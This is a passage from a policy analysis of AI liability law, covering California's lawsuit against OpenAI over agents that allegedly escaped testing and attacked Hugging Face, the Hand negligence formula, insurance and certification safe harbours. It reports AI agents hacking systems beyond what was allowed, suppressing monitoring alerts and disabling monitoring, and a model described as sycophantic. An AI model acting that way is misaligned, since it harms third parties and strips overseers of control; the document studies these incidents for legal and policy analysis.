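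Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured, AI time horizons would double five times in that period, making them 32 times as long. A law that named particular tests would probably be out of date before it took effect. Permanent access for skilled inspectors would stay useful for longer, if the government could hire them.

### Enforcement so far

California has begun to take legal action against OpenAI, though mainly under laws other than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in November. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition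 and nuisance law instead of SB 53.

Legislators are already trying to change the law. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. It would also make developers disclose incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The Legislature can take up the bill in January. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, wants that law to cover more companies. Newsom's administration has recommended baseline safety standards and a "kill switch", both of which were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

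## How lawsuits and liability can change internal processes

When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied mainly on unfair competition and nuisance laws, which contain no rules about how to test an AI model. Lawsuits like this can still change how a developer works. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent will ask what precautions the company took.

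### The price of reasonable care

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. The best-known account of reasonable care in American law comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (*B*), the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the resulting loss (*L*). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

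*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most safeguards make an accident less likely without ruling it out, so *P* becomes the reduction in probability. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a control that cuts the chance of a $2 billion harm from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. On average, the control prevents harm worth

(0.05 − 0.01) × $2 billion = $80 million.

This is more than the control costs, so a court applying the Hand formula would expect the developer to have it.

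A developer that had to pay for the whole harm would adopt the control without a judge's involvement, since it would spend $50 million to avoid $80 million in expected losses. But if it can lose only $1 million, the most California can fine it for one violation of SB 53, the control is worth $40,000 to it (0.04 × $1 million). The control pays for itself only if the developer stands to lose more than $1.25 billion.

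Some laws impose *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was. Under such a law, the control would save the developer $80 million by lowering its expected payments from $100 million to $20 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer with the control would owe nothing even if the harm happened, so it would save the full $100 million. Negligence therefore gives a developer a slightly stronger reason to take any precaution that a court will ask about, but no reason to take one that the judge and the victims have never heard of. Since a developer knows its models much better than they do, this is an argument for strict liability.

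Negligence does have an advantage when technology changes quickly, because courts ask what is reasonable and not only what is usual. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver on board. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The paper argues that voluntary guidance on managing AI risk already carries legal weight, because courts can use it to decide what is reasonable. A court could similarly use one developer's good monitoring as evidence against a competitor that had none. This would push developers to raise standards that competition gives them a reason to loosen.

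Under the same formula, developers must also take more precautions as models become more dangerous. Suppose last year's model carried a 3 per cent risk, which the control would have cut to 1 per cent. The control would then have prevented $40 million of harm on average, less than its price, so the developer could reasonably have left it out. Leaving it out of this year's model would be unreasonable, even though the law hasn't changed. But the formula is hard to apply because the answer depends on whether the control reduces the risk by two percentage points or four, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely.

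### Harms that a company cannot pay for

A developer can't lose more than it owns, even if the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. If its assets are worth $1 billion, the control's four-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth at most $40 million to its shareholders. The control costs more than that, so they would be better off without it. The gap between the control's value to the public and its value to shareholders grows with the size of the harm. If the harm were $100 billion, the same reduction in risk would be worth $4 billion to the public but only $400 million to the shareholders of a company with $10 billion in assets.

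Developers also have to believe somebody would win the case. In the original example, the control is no longer worth its price if the chance that a court makes the developer pay falls below 62.5 per cent (0.625 × $80 million = $50 million). The real chance could easily be lower, because victims of an attack that used several companies' models might struggle to prove which model caused the damage.

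Insurance could make the developer pay some of the cost of harm before it happens. To cover the $2 billion harm, an insurer would need to charge at least $100 million without the control and $20 million with it, plus its own expenses, so the control would save the developer $80 million in premiums. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the control works. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same, and insurance will weaken their reasons to be careful. A company with only $1 billion to lose also has little reason to buy $2 billion of cover unless the law requires it.

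Kierans and colleagues cite a study in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a nuclear operator manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. But the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. An AI-assisted pandemic could also cost far more than any insurer or developer could pay. The prospect of paying for it is too weak an incentive to take precautions, so governments would have to require them directly.

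### California v. OpenAI

California is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. In the complaint, the Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of health information.

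The state makes these allegations on "information and belief" and still has to prove them. At least one detail differs from OpenAI's August account. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. In the August account, OpenAI's staff made the connection after an internal alert, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. The difference bears on whether OpenAI's own detection worked at all.

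The allegation most relevant to OpenAI's internal processes is that the company broke its own policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, one of those policies is the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework. If the state is relying on the framework's appendix of safeguards, OpenAI can reply that the appendix only gives examples of safeguards and doesn't promise to use them.

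The deception claim avoids part of this difficulty. If OpenAI told the public that it was monitoring its tests closely when it wasn't, the state doesn't need to show that any rule required it to do so. But a developer can stop deceiving people either by monitoring more or by promising less. The nuisance claim is harder to escape by promising less, because it concerns the danger to the community and not only what OpenAI said about it.

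The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about roughly a third of them. But the figures may not be comparable, because a loss of control could be anything from one agent reaching a forbidden website to hundreds of agents attacking a company, and OpenAI might have disclosed only the more serious cases. Outsiders can't check this without detailed information about all the incidents OpenAI knows of, which the state says the company refused to give.

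OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI also said it had notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misalignment (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). Other developers' models did hack real systems during tests, so OpenAI has a fair point about being singled out. But this doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people. It would also be a weak defence to a negligence claim, which the state has not brought, if an affordable monitor could have stopped the attack.

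The state wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or $5,000 from the two together. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it treated each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face as a violation, OpenAI would owe $88 million. A penalty of $1.25 billion, the break-even point in the earlier example, would take 250,000 violations, and to reach that number the state would probably have to count each misled customer as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

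The orders the state seeks over OpenAI's conduct could matter more for future products than the money. The state wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. A judge could, for example, forbid tests of hacking ability unless a working monitor covered every agent. OpenAI would need a court's permission to weaken an order like that, whereas it can rewrite its own framework. It also decided for itself when to resume training its most capable models after a pause that lasted from 25 September to 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire.

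### Other suits and a federal inquiry

Seven weeks before California sued, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) brought its own case over the Hugging Face attack. It asked the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

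That law removes one defence, but LASST may still have to show what OpenAI knew, because it accuses the company of accessing Hugging Face's systems "knowingly". The warnings in May and June are evidence that OpenAI's staff knew agents were getting out, but they don't prove that anyone knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Liability that depends on knowledge can also give a company a reason not to look for problems. Negligence liability is better in this respect, because a court can find that failing to look was unreasonable.

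Florida's case against OpenAI includes claims of negligence and strict liability. According to PPC Land (2026), the state filed it in June over ChatGPT, seeks up to $10,000 per violation and names Sam Altman personally. Under OpenAI's framework, Altman makes the final decision on safeguards, so a claim against him puts pressure on him and could affect his choices even if the company could easily afford to lose.

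The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining OpenAI and Anthropic for possible consumer protection violations and has sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not shown that either company broke the law. But legal risk can influence a company before it pays anything, because investors can react to a warning like Anthropic's long before any court rules.

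### Late judgments, silent staff and paperwork

Compensation comes after the harm, often years later. METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continued and California's case took two years, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold before the case ended. If the judge then wrote detailed rules for the tests OpenAI ran in July 2026, the company might no longer be using those tests.

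A small accident can lead to a lawsuit before a large one happens. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets. Paying for that damage would hardly affect OpenAI's budget, so an ordinary claim for compensation would probably change little. California's nuisance claim is more useful because the court can consider what might happen next time.

Lawsuits can also make managers afraid that their own records will be used against them. In November 2025 seven suits claimed that OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). California's complaint even uses findings that OpenAI published itself. Boone notes that the state cites a report from early October in which OpenAI said agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring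 alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI research from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

If OpenAI had kept these findings to itself, the state would have had less to put in its complaint. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell engineers to raise concerns by phone and leave nothing in writing. This could be dangerous at OpenAI, where the people leading the response in July didn't know what other staff had learned about the message board in June. Fewer written warnings would make such gaps more likely.

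The law can reduce companies' fear that documenting or fixing a problem will create evidence against them. California's Evidence Code already stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence. Legislators could give similar protection to internal warnings that the company acted on promptly and reported to a regulator. Protecting all internal warnings would go too far, because a warning that managers ignored may be the best evidence that they were careless.

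A company can also keep records mainly to impress a court. Krawiec found that companies could lower their liability with compliance systems that may have prevented very little. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance procedures. Kierans and colleagues want AI developers to record difficult trade-offs and the reasons for them, instead of just listing completed steps. Such records would be more useful, but they would also help plaintiffs more. Under the Hand formula, a written plan has value only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. But a judge who can't tell whether a control works may accept proof that it exists instead.

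Courts and regulators can make the same mistake in their orders. The outside assessments that the FTC first required of Facebook missed serious weaknesses, and the agency later had to demand independent testing. An order against OpenAI might work better if it required a specific result, such as stopping an escaped agent within 30 minutes, and had an independent expert check this with unannounced drills. OpenAI could then change its monitors as its models changed without returning to court each time.

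### Certification in exchange for protection from suits

Developers could also gain legal protection by improving their processes before anything goes wrong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer that volunteered for certification and met a "heightened standard of care" would be protected from civil claims for harm caused by customers who misuse its models. Ball favours overseeing the whole company instead of individual models, as in the proposal written with Ramakrishnan.

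A safe harbour is worth only as much to a developer as the liability it removes. A developer expecting $80 million in misuse claims might spend $50 million on extra safeguards to avoid them, but one expecting $40,000 in claims would not. Weak liability therefore gives developers little reason to join, which is a problem for people who oppose AI liability but favour a safe harbour.

A certified developer would no longer face lawsuits over misuse, so the threat of those suits would give it no reason to do more than the certifier required. The certifier would need to recognise when a safeguard had stopped working on newer models, which existing assessors already find difficult. Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. This could encourage better methods, but developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's proposal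 includes government oversight and other safeguards to prevent that.

The protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because no customer misused anything. It makes some sense to treat customer misuse differently from failures in a developer's own tests, because a developer can control its tests much more fully than it can control millions of customers. But Kierans and colleagues think AI developers should remain responsible for misuse, as in nuclear power, where an operator stays liable for harm caused by outsiders if its security was inadequate.

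Kierans and colleagues also recommend certification, but would link it to a cap on liability. In the earlier example, any cap below $1.25 billion would leave the developer without a financial reason to buy the $50 million control, so the certifier would have to require it. The government could preserve some of the financial incentive by ending the cap whenever a developer starts using a model more capable than any the certifier has examined. The developer would then face uncapped liability for the new model until it showed that its safeguards still worked.
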